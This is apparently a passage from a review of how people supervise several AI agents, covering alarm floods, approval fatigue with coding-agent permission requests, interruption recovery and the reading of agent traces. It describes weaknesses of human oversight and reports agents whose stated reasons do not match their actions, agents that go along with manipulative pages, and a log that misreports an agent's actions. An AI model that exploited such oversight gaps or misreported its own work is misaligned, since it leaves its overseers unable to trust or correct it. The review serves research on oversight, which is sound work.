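On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind.

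An indicator light also misled the operators. It went out when the control system sent the valve a command to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The word "running" beside agent A was similarly misleading, because the agent had already finished.

The American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191, both widely used in the process industries, give benchmark alarm rates for a single operator. In normal running, about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable, and about two in that time is the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is classed as an alarm flood.

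If the detector described above checked each of six agents every five minutes, it would produce about four alerts an hour, which is within the benchmark. If it checked them every minute, and a fault was still present at 1% of checks, it would produce about 21 alerts an hour, or 3.5 every ten minutes, and nearly 18 of the 21 would be false. The benchmarks are also meant for an operator whose main job is to watch the plant. A developer who is answering messages and reviewing code can probably handle fewer alerts.

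Alarm floods often come from a single fault. If the service that runs the 40 tests crashed, agents B, C and E might all raise alerts within a minute, and a list sorted by time would show them as three separate problems. Grouping alerts by likely cause would help, but the system would need information about how the agents depend on each other.

### Warnings beside a map

Bahodi and colleagues tested how warnings change the way people supervise robots. They asked 22 people, mostly students, to keep simulated robots on their planned paths, and analysed the results of 21, leaving out one person who chose to watch and never intervened. Everyone supervised a group of three robots and a group of six, both with and without warnings, for two and a half minutes at a time.

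Every five seconds, one robot veered 15 degrees off its path. Six seconds later it either returned to the path on its own or stopped. Participants could correct it sooner by selecting it in a list and clicking on its path on a map. A robot earned 10 points for each second on its path, 5 for each second off it and none once it had stopped. In the sessions with warnings, an orange icon appeared in the list beside any robot that strayed, while in the others participants had to notice the deviation on the map.

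Warnings made the most difference when people supervised six robots. Without warnings, they took an average of 2.1 seconds longer to correct a stray robot, compared with 1.0 second longer when they supervised three. With six robots, the median participant let two stop when there were no warnings and none when there were.

With warnings, people corrected six robots about as quickly as three. The researchers kept the total number of deviations the same, so the larger team gave people more robots to monitor without giving them more deviations to correct. The result therefore doesn't show that people could have handled twice as many deviations. Each robot in the larger team also deviated less often, which may be why participants rated the robots as more capable when there were six.

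The evidence on where people looked comes from interviews, because Bahodi and colleagues did not track eye movements. More than half the participants said that when they had warnings, they watched the list and used the map mainly to redirect robots. Six still preferred the map. One person described answering one warning after another and losing sight of the other robots.

The researchers conclude that warnings can make people lose their overview. That is plausible, but they did not measure awareness, and an overview had little value in this task. Every deviation triggered a warning, there were no false alarms, and no robot depended on another, so it was sensible to watch the list. Losing the overview would matter if a problem arose that the warnings didn't cover, like the conflict between agents B and C. A future experiment could include such a problem and record how long people take to find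 it.

### How explicit an alert has to be

An alert also takes time to read or hear. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested whether a spoken assistant could save time by leaving out what people could work out for themselves. The 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers, six for each of four delivery drones, and clicked on any that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four critical events. A briefing beforehand covered about 75% of the events in some scenes and about 30% in others.

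Participants worked with one of two assistants, neither of which had time to announce every problem. The first named each problem in full ("drone 3, battery low") in the order they arose, until it ran out of time. The second used a model of what the participant already knew to choose which problems to announce, when, and in how much detail. For example, a participant whose briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery might hear only "battery low". Full alerts averaged 2.8 seconds and shortened ones 1.7.

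| | Full alerts in order | Selective alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Critical events caught, all scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Caught when the briefing covered few events | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Caught when the briefing covered most events | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Events missing from the briefing that the assistant announced | 38.3% | 94.1% |
| Late events caught | 47.3% | 89.5% |

The difference in scenes with a fuller briefing was not statistically significant. People understood the shortened alerts well, finding a matching problem after 95.3% of them, compared with 97.9% of the full alerts from the same assistant. They also clicked about half a second sooner after the alert began.

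However, the shortening was probably not the main reason the selective assistant helped. The paper's supplement lists every alert. In the scenes where the briefing covered few events, 17 of the selective assistant's 23 spoken alerts named both the drone and the reading, and seven of those ten scenes had no shortened alerts. Shortened alerts were more common in the scenes with a fuller briefing (15 of 26), where the gain was small and uncertain. This suggests that most of the benefit came from announcing problems that people didn't expect. Das and colleagues also caution that the choice of problems, the timing and the wording varied together.

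People did worse in the more complex scenes, which had four critical events instead of three. Their odds of catching any given event were about 37% lower, which for a typical participant means the probability fell from about 89% to 83%. They were also slower, and their picture of the scene afterwards was less accurate. The analysis did not test whether the selective assistant was more useful in complex scenes, and a difference of one event is too small to show what would happen with ten.

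Selective alerts helped people act without reliably improving their awareness. After each scene, participants marked which numbers they believed had become critical, and the two groups were about equally accurate. One participant said of the problems that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". The lack of improvement may not matter if the operator only has to react, but it would matter to a developer who later has to explain to a colleague what went wrong.

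The selective assistant also had an advantage over a real system, because the researchers had written the briefings and could tell it accurately what each person had read. A real system has to guess what a developer already knows. The alert "Conflict again" would be enough for someone who had dealt with the first conflict between B and C, but useless to someone who never knew about it.

### When an alert stops the work

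Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Such a request is an alert that also blocks the agent until somebody answers.

A request for approval is harder to ignore than an ordinary alert because the agent waits for an answer, but this also encourages a quick yes. Approving takes one click and lets the work continue. Reading the request carefully keeps the agent waiting, and refusing means it needs new instructions or has to find another way. The person sees these delays immediately, while the harm from a bad approval may appear much later.

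Several agents can produce more requests than a person can read. If six agents each ask once every five minutes, the developer receives 12 requests in ten minutes, which would count as an alarm flood in a chemical plant. Reading each request properly for 30 seconds would take six of those ten minutes, whereas approving each after a two-second glance would take 24 seconds.

### The argument about approval fatigue

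Approval fatigue is a decline in the attention people pay to requests as they approve more of them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) include it in a larger argument that supervising agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. They first point out that a person who uses an agent to get work done must also judge whether each of its actions is safe. This requires following the agent's plan, its earlier actions and a large amount of text that appears faster than anyone can read.

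People under this load look for shortcuts and tend to accept what the agent proposes. With long use, they also get less practice at the work itself and become worse at recognizing mistakes. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work when training agents, careless approvals could reward agents for plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely.

The paper is a position paper and reports no new data, and the support for its steps varies:

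| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| People pay less attention as they approve more requests | Anthropic's description of its users, and developers' own accounts |
| Developers use shortcuts to judge an agent's work | A study of experienced developers, who trusted an agent's plan as a guide to its actions and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests |
| Long use weakens the skills that supervision needs | Studies of other uses of AI, such as brain recordings from people writing essays with a language model |
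| Careless approvals train agents to seek easy approval | None directly; the paper presents this as a possibility |
| Changes to displays and working practices would help | Research on other kinds of automation and AI advice; the paper does not test its proposals |

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize an action within a plan still in progress. This difference is real, but it shows only that adapting may be harder. Records of what people do as they gain experience are better evidence of whether they adapt.

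### What users approve

Most of the published records come from Anthropic and concern its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97% and reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands (instructions to the operating system).

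A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive person would approve 97% of all requests. To measure attention, researchers need to know how people respond to requests that they should refuse.

The later post describes an experiment that comes closer to this. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them do coding work in a test environment. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

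This is the most direct evidence here for approval fatigue, but it has several weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command did damage, so they may have been less careful than real users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who approved everything quickly from the start, in which case fatigue would not explain the whole drop. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product that replaces most permission requests with an automated check.

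That check blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. For commands as obvious as these, asking a person to approve each request in this way would add very little to a good automated check.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in this study, new users gave Claude Code full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's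 work steps compared with about 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Such adaptation would fit both trends, but people who go on to use the agent hundreds of times may have trusted it more from the beginning, or have safer work for it. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether experienced users stopped the agent at the right moments.

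With automatic approval, the developer has no requests to answer and again has to decide when to check on the agents, which is the problem alerts were meant to solve.

### Fewer requests, ranked by risk

A common argument about approval fatigue is that people would pay attention if they received fewer requests and saw the risky ones first. Along these lines, Mitchell and colleagues propose specifying in advance what an agent may do without asking, and letting it finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews all the changes at once.

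Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. People clearly do more than approve automatically when asked about a whole plan. However, a rejected plan is not necessarily dangerous, because the user may just want a different approach. Plans may also need changing more often than single commands do, so we can't tell from the two rates how much attention people pay to each.

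Anthropic's testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later, which also suggests that a shorter run of requests would help. But tiredness from answering requests can explain only a small part of their failures, since they approved most of the dangerous commands even early on. Fewer requests would not help much if people don't read the first ones either.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to show how sending a person fewer requests could make a system safer. A language model gave 125 agent actions a risk score, and the simulation sent those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews was

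r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before getting tired. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
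|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, so it cannot show that real reviewers do. The percentages also depend on an unusual set of actions, in which 83 of the 125 needed a person's approval or should never have run, by Turan's labels. Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary coding, so the safest share to review would probably be far lower than 64%.

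Ranking requests also requires some agreement about what is risky. Turan had a language model label the same actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this, but whoever designs a ranking would have to settle such differences for the people who use it.

The drone experiment by Das and colleagues provides better evidence that selection can help, because it measured what people did. Participants caught more unexpected problems when the assistant concentrated on those. But they were trying to find problems, had only seconds to do so, and were not tired from approving routine requests. Ranking also doesn't always work. Crandall's display highlighted the robots that most needed help, and operators scored no better with it.

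Suppose agents make 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A person who reviews every request and refuses 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, would stop about 14. The detector described at the start of this section would flag 590 requests, 95 of them dangerous. A person who reviews only those and refuses dangerous requests at the testers' early rate of 17% would stop about 16.

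Filtering would therefore remove 94% of the requests but barely improve safety, unless people read the remaining ones more carefully. They might, because one request in six would be dangerous instead of one in a hundred. If they refused half of the dangerous requests, they would stop about 48.

None of these studies measured whether people become more careful when they receive fewer requests. Anthropic's post gives no figures on how people answer the few requests that the automated check leaves to them. To find out, researchers could give one group of developers every request and another group only the riskiest tenth, plant the same dangerous commands in both sets, and compare how many each group refuses.

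Until someone has done this, it would be unwise to make a person's approval the only protection against an irreversible action. If agent D asked to delete the old orders after converting them, a backup would protect the shop even if the developer approved the request without reading it.

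## Switching between agents and catching up

While the developer reads agent D's request to delete the old orders, the other five agents keep working unobserved. An alert can prompt the developer to switch to D, but the developer still has to find out afterwards what the others did.

### What happens during an absence

Suppose the developer reads B's trace until 14:20 and then spends 40 minutes on a colleague's code. At 14:20, A is designing the new order format, B is editing the function that adds up an order, and 24 tests pass. By 15:00, the developer's memory of A is out of date because A finished at 14:50.

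The conflict between B and C is harder to discover because it may leave no visible difference. If C has undone B's change and B has put it back, the function and the number of passing tests are the same as they were at 14:20. Only the edit history shows that the two agents have spent 40 minutes undoing each other's work.

Meanwhile F may have written five new help pages, which could easily be the most noticeable change but the least important. So the developer has to find out what changed and then work out which changes affect the release.

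People also need time to remember what they were doing. Perry (2019) describes a theory in which the cues that help someone resume a task fade during an interruption. In *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, Altmann and Trafton (2007) timed people's responses after more than 13,000 interruptions. People responded slowly at first and sped up over about ten responses, or 15 seconds. The researchers attribute this to people retrieving the context from memory piece by piece.

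Someone returning to a half-written email after an interruption may mostly need to remember where they left off. Agents keep working during the interruption, so a developer could remember the state of the work at 14:20 perfectly and still not know that agent A has finished.

### Replays, markers and a table of changes

*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared several ways to help people find changes they had missed. The 35 participants watched about 50 aircraft on a map and reported significant changes, such as an unknown aircraft losing height or coming within 25 miles of their ship. Each 15-minute scenario contained about 36 of these changes and five interruptions of 30 seconds or two minutes. The screen went blank during an interruption, but the aircraft kept moving.

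Each participant used one of five displays:

- Map only: the current situation, with data on any aircraft the participant selected.
- Plain replay: a button that replayed everything since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed.
- Marked replay: the same replay, with red triangles on aircraft as they changed.
- Markers: red triangles on the live map, which stayed until the participant reported the change.
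- Change table: a list of the time, aircraft and type of each change. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map.

After an interruption, people with the table took an average of 10 seconds to report a change, compared with 23 seconds for those with only the map and 32 seconds for those with the plain replay. People with the table missed nothing, while those with the plain replay missed about half of the changes that happened during interruptions. The average times leave out changes people never reported, so they understate how much the table helped.

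People responded more slowly with the plain replay than with no aid. The replay covered a two-minute absence in six seconds, but people still had to spot the changes themselves, at 20 times the usual speed. Even so, they used it about 30 times per scenario, and St. John and colleagues think its realism made it seem more useful than it was.

Adding markers to the replay reduced misses, and keeping the markers on the live map reduced them further. But people with the live markers also made the most wrong reports, because the triangle used as a marker showed which aircraft had changed but not how. A flashing row on the developer's display would have the same weakness.

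Participants could largely copy their answers from the table, because the software logged the same changes they had to report. A real table might not have this advantage. The result shows that people learn what changed much faster from a list, but not that they can judge which changes matter. A list of every edit by six coding agents could run to hundreds of rows.

### Timelines for drone supervisors

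In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Scott, Mercier and colleagues, 2006), participants also had to decide what to do about the changes. Nine students each supervised four drones for 35 minutes and left the room six times for about two minutes. All had a message history with critical events in red. Some also had a timeline of event icons, and selecting an icon showed the map as it had been at that moment. Others could also replay any period at about ten times normal speed.

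Some decisions depended on what had happened while the student was away. In one case, a threat area lay across a drone's route and had been moving south, so the best detour was around the north side. A student who saw only the area's current position could not have known this.

Recovery time did not differ significantly between the three versions (p = 0.63). Students with either kind of timeline reported 90% of events, compared with 75% for those without, but with only nine students this is weak evidence. Scott and colleagues call the improvement in simple decisions significant at a threshold of 0.1, although the p-value was 0.102.

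The researchers' observations are more useful than the averages. After complex changes, students tended to recover faster by jumping between icons than by replaying, probably because a replay includes the uneventful time between events. Students relied mainly on the icons for threats and targets, and several found the timeline cluttered. The researchers recommend showing only events that are relevant to the operator's goals.

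*Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008) describes a second experiment, which tested a timeline for someone supervising a whole drone team. The 12 participants worked mainly from large wall displays, and those with the timeline had it on a separate tablet. The timeline made no significant difference to recovery time or decision accuracy. However, according to computer logs, only two people ever selected anything on it, so the experiment provides little evidence of what a timeline can do for people who use it.

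Five participants said they had compared the map with their memory of it. Another six had done this and also noted the time they left, so they could check for newer messages when they returned. An operator relying on memory alone would miss the conflict between B and C, since the function may look unchanged. Noting the time works better, and a display could do it automatically by marking everything that happened since the operator last looked.

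Participants found it distracting to look back and forth between the tablet and the walls, so the timeline's position may have been part of the problem. Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings later tested an interactive timeline again in *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks*. People in that study recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately with the timeline, according to the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*.

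### ParallelPilot

Coding agents can write a summary of their work as well as a list of events. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that does this for several agents at once, after interviewing 14 developers who regularly run agents in parallel.

Among the 14 developers, running three agents at a time was most common. Ten kept every agent visible on their screens, and seven kept written notes of what each agent had done. The developers still missed things, most often errors and questions that left an agent waiting. One returned to a window and could no longer remember or find the instructions they had given there.

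ParallelPilot has three parts. Before the agents start, a planning view shows which tasks would change the same file and which need another task's output. While the agents work, a logger keeps a full record, a medium-length summary and a one-line summary for each one. A dashboard shows the one-line summaries, highlights agents that have finished, stalled or asked a question, and has a button that opens the agent's window. In the six-agent example, the planning view might have shown the overlap between B and C before 13:00.

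Sixteen other developers then worked on two small software projects, one with ParallelPilot and one with an ordinary coding assistant. They had 20 minutes to complete six tasks in each.

| Result | Source | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | Measured | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | Measured | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Time spent (minutes) | Measured | 16.3 | 13.8 |
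| Most agents running at once | Measured | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | Self-rated, 1 to 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | Self-rated, 1 to 7 | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knew what each agent was working on | Self-rated, 1 to 7 | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Felt in control | Self-rated, 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The differences in time spent and in knowing what each agent was doing were borderline after correction for the number of tests, and the difference in control was not significant. The other differences in the table were significant.

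The measured gains are large, but they don't show that people caught up faster after switching. ParallelPilot also divided up the work and wrote the agents' starting instructions, which could account for much of the extra speed. Long and colleagues tested it as a whole and say they can't separate the effects of its parts. They checked that completed tasks matched real changes in the code, but participants didn't have to review or merge that code, so the completed work wasn't necessarily ready to use.

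The awareness results are weaker evidence because participants rated their own awareness and nobody tested what they knew. As with SART, these ratings may partly reflect confidence. SAGAT questions could have shown whether participants knew which agent was waiting and what it was waiting for.

The summaries are also largely untested. Participants rated the logs 5.1 out of 7 for usefulness, below the dashboard (6.9) and the planning view (6.6). The main results do not include recovery times or counts of missed changes, so we cannot yet rank summaries against the change table or a replay. A summary is shorter than a list of events, but the model that writes it may omit an important event.

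In interviews, some participants described a drawback of easier tracking. Two said that checking each agent by hand had refreshed their memory of its work. Another said that with ParallelPilot they tended to keep going and were less likely to inspect anything deeply. This may help explain why people felt better informed but no more successful at redirecting agents.

### Waiting for one agent

An operator with a single agent can avoid having to catch up by watching it work. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports why 12 people who used agents daily found this difficult when a wait lasted from a few seconds to several minutes. Those who stayed often felt they were wasting time on a trace they couldn't follow. Those who left got absorbed in something else, or kept interrupting it to check whether the agent had finished.

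Researchers designed a panel called Sidecar that appears beside the agent's chat in the same browser tab. It lists choices the agent made that the user didn't specify, along with ideas for what to do next. The user can ask the panel questions and use it to draft the next instruction, but the panel can't change the agent's work.

Sixteen people each did one task with the panel and one without it. Each task was either making short videos or building a small web tool. The median wait was just over a minute in both conditions. Without the panel, participants left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of their waiting time on other tabs. With it, they left during 7 of 63 waits and spent 13% of the time on other tabs.

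This shows that people stayed on the page, but not that they watched the agent. Many said they looked at the panel more than at the code in the main chat, and the logs could not show whether someone was looking at a phone. Ratings of how well people understood what the agent was doing rose from 4.5 to 5 out of 7, which was not statistically significant. But six participants said the panel helped them discover an unwanted decision before the agent finished.

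With the panel, reported mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Some of this demand came from thinking about the task itself, which participants welcomed, but they also had to interpret each suggestion and relate it to the agent's work. Suggestions were tiring when they concerned distant steps or arrived before participants had finished considering the previous one. The task was short and the panel unfamiliar, which may have added to the effort. The lower demand without the panel also had a downside, since participants spent some of those waits shopping or texting.

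A reliable estimate of the wait would help people decide whether to leave. Pu and colleagues tried to get one from a language model, based on the user's request and the agent's first steps. The estimates were too inaccurate to use and tended to be too long. The researchers suspect this is because agents try different approaches and backtrack, which makes their work less predictable than a routine computing job. The panel instead used the elapsed time to decide how many suggestions to show.

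### Keep watching or help the operator return

A designer can try to hold the operator's attention on an agent, as Sidecar does, or let the operator leave and make it easy to return, as a change table does. To see when holding attention is worthwhile, suppose an agent runs for 20 minutes and has a 10% chance of going wrong at some random moment, and that its mistake would otherwise be noticed only at the end. Someone who watches and stops the agent as soon as it goes wrong saves an average of 10 minutes on each failed run, or 1 minute per run averaged over all runs (0.1 × 10). Watching takes an average of 19 minutes per run (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10).

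The ratio is the same for a run of any length. Even if every run went wrong, watching would only break even, with an average of 10 minutes spent and 10 saved. Continuous watching therefore needs some other justification:

- The agent could do harm that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of the old orders.
- The operator can use the wait for the same task, for example to draft the next instruction.
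- The wait is too short to start anything else.

Helping the operator catch up on returning makes more sense when runs are long, mistakes are reversible and the software keeps a reliable record of changes. It is also the only practical choice when there are too many agents to watch. Fan-out is an estimate of that limit. The operator can also combine the two approaches by staying for one risky step and leaving the rest to run.

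For the developer who returns at 15:00, a display designed for catching up could begin with three lines:

- A finished at 14:50, but D has not received its file.
- B and C have repeatedly reversed each other's edits to the same function since 14:20.
- The number of passing tests was 24 at 14:20 and is 24 now.

Each line should link to the evidence behind it, such as the edits, so the developer can check the claim before giving B or C new instructions. The list can leave out F's help pages because they don't affect the release.

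## Reading the activity records of language-model agents

A link from a summary to its evidence usually leads a developer to an agent's trace, which combines several kinds of record. For example, Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for supervising an agent that uses a web browser, shows the agent's plan, a description of each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots, and a live view of the browser.

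| Record | What the operator can learn from it | What it can omit or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Which commands, clicks and edits the agent made | Whether they had the intended effect |
| Messages | What the agent exchanged with people or other agents | Anything that went by an unrecorded route |
| Stated reasons | The agent's own account of why it acted | What actually led to the action |
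| Screenshots | How the screen looked at one moment | Changes between screenshots and anything off screen |
| Summaries | The main points of many steps | Steps that the summarizing model skipped or misread |

Most of a trace is irrelevant to any one question. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 web-agent traces and marked by hand the steps a person would need to verify the answer. The traces averaged 12.3 steps, of which 3.1 were evidence. The rest were mostly page loading, scrolling, abandoned searches and failed attempts.

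### Why stated reasons can mislead

A language model generates its stated reason for an action as text, just as it generates the command or click itself. The stated reason is not a measurement of the process that selected the action, and may not match it. Zhang and colleagues cite research that found such mismatches even in highly capable models. In their example, a summary describes how an agent found a product that met every condition, but the agent never applied the right filters and missed a better product.

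An agent can also reason correctly and then not act on that reasoning. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, gave web agents tasks on pages with manipulative elements, such as consent boxes that were already ticked. Some agents noted the manipulation in their reasoning but went along with it when avoiding it would have taken extra steps. An operator who read only the reasoning might assume the agent had avoided the manipulation.

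Even the log's account of what an agent did may be false. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent added only two items to a shopping cart but the log listed three, and the participant believed the log.

An operator can check an action against the cart, the file or the test results. The agent's motive is harder to check because no other record contains it. Suppose agent B states that it rewrote a function to fix a rounding error. The developer can undo the rounding change and see whether the same tests fail again. This would show whether the change fixed the error, but not whether B made it for that reason. Displays that include an agent's reasons for transparency therefore add the part of the trace that is hardest to verify.

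### Status without content

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* takes a different approach and leaves the content out. Under this draft of October 2026, agents report their state but never their prompts, messages or output. The state has several independent parts, including:

- Lifecycle: whether the agent is, for example, idle, busy, paused or offline.
- Health: whether something is limiting it, such as a missing tool or an exhausted budget.
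- Task: whether each task is, for example, working, waiting for input, waiting for approval, completed or failed.

An agent can therefore be busy and in poor health while one of its tasks waits for approval.

The protocol also has a rule for old information. Each agent declares how often it will send a heartbeat, from every second to every 300 seconds. If the status server receives no heartbeat for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent unreachable and should mark its last known task as stale. This takes 25 seconds with a 10-second interval but 12.5 minutes with the longest one, and until then the display may still show an agent that has stopped as busy.

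An agent can keep sending heartbeats after it has stopped doing useful work. Under an optional rule, each agent counts its completed steps, and the server marks the agent as stalled if the count doesn't rise for a set time while a task is supposed to be under way.

In the six-agent example, this would help with some of the problems at 15:00. If the agents reported accurately, A's task would be marked "completed" and D's "input-required". But B and C would still appear to be working normally, because the rule detects only agents that take no steps, and every edit counts as a step whether or not it achieves anything. D would look normal too if it reported that it was working, since each search for A's file also counts as a step.

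Other components can also report on an agent. If C repeatedly called B and got no answer, the server would show C's report of this next to B's own report of good health. This gives the operator a second source of information about B, which most of the trace displays below don't provide.

The specification reports no test of its illustrative dashboard with operators. It suggests a small trial comparing the dashboard with an existing display during staged delays and timeouts. The trial would mainly test whether the states are accurate, not whether people understand them or act sooner.

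### What people missed in the full trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Washington ran three studies of how people check a web agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI to run three tasks at once: putting a pizza in a shopping cart, listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical errors, the person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

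The errors were small but changed the answer. In six aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

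Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many focused on the final answer or opened the trace only if something in the answer looked wrong. This is a sensible way to save time, but it can miss an estimated ticket price, because the resulting total looks as plausible as a correct one. One participant saw that the agent was not on the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

These error rates don't show how often operators miss mistakes in general. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, and the rates combine the agent's mistakes with people's failure to correct them. Some of the errors were also a matter of opinion. One participant who received five of the six tuna recipes noticed that one was missing but considered five good enough.

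### Three shorter versions

For the second study, the researchers designed three ways to condense a trace:

- Flowchart: a diagram of the agent's main actions in order.
- Citation: a short written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots.
- Specification: a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be correct, and a list of assumptions the agent made.

Participants judged whether the answers to finished tasks were correct. They saw two wrong answers and one right one with each design, and could always consult the full trace.

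| Design | Correct judgments when the answer was wrong | Correct judgments overall | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 |

The ranking is tentative. Each design was tested on its own tasks, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. Each figure in the first column is based on only about 23 judgments. The times also include thinking aloud, which the researchers encouraged.

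Participants' explanations are better evidence of why people miss errors. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. But a reasonable process can contain a badly executed step, such as opening the right page and reading the wrong price. A flowchart shows that the agent visited the page, but not that it read the wrong price.

However, participants also struggled when a design separated the evidence from the process. They returned to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. They ranked the full Magentic-UI display last for overall preference but first for how well it supported checking.

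Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions and wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found. Ordinary traces show this poorly because they describe what the agent did. For example, an agent that converts old orders might list the assumption "treated orders without a currency as US dollars". The developer could judge that line in seconds but might never find the assumption among hundreds of database commands.

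### Faster checks with the same errors missed

The final interface combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and selecting it scrolled the trace to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with an ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

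The researchers report differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread, with a correction for small samples. Participants who correctly identified an error took an average of 270.8 seconds with the ordinary trace and 229.6 with the new interface. The spread was about 61.7 seconds, so

g ≈ (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 = −0.67,

and the correction brings this to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

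| | Ordinary trace | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, all judgments (s) | 233 | 221 | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, errors found (s) | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence, all judgments (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, errors missed (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

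The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. The published averages imply that they found the same number of wrong answers with each interface, 13 of 24.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, participants were about equally confident whether they found an error (3.54) or missed it (3.64). With the new interface, they were more confident when they missed an error (4.82) than when they found one (4.23). An operator who rechecked only the answers they felt least sure of would therefore tend to skip those where they had missed an error.

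All of these estimates are uncertain. Only the interval for confidence about missed errors excludes zero, and it barely does. That estimate is based on 11 missed errors with each interface, some of which must have come from the same people.

The green ticks are a likely cause of the false confidence. The researchers prepared the marks by hand from the agent's trace. If the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick, which made the mistake more convincing. Ticks would be more useful if they came from an independent check.

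The study may also overstate how well people check agents' work in everyday use. Many participants solved the tasks themselves in the browser, and several said they would not make that effort for ordinary, low-stakes tasks. This checking could also have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

### Live pages, timelines and layers

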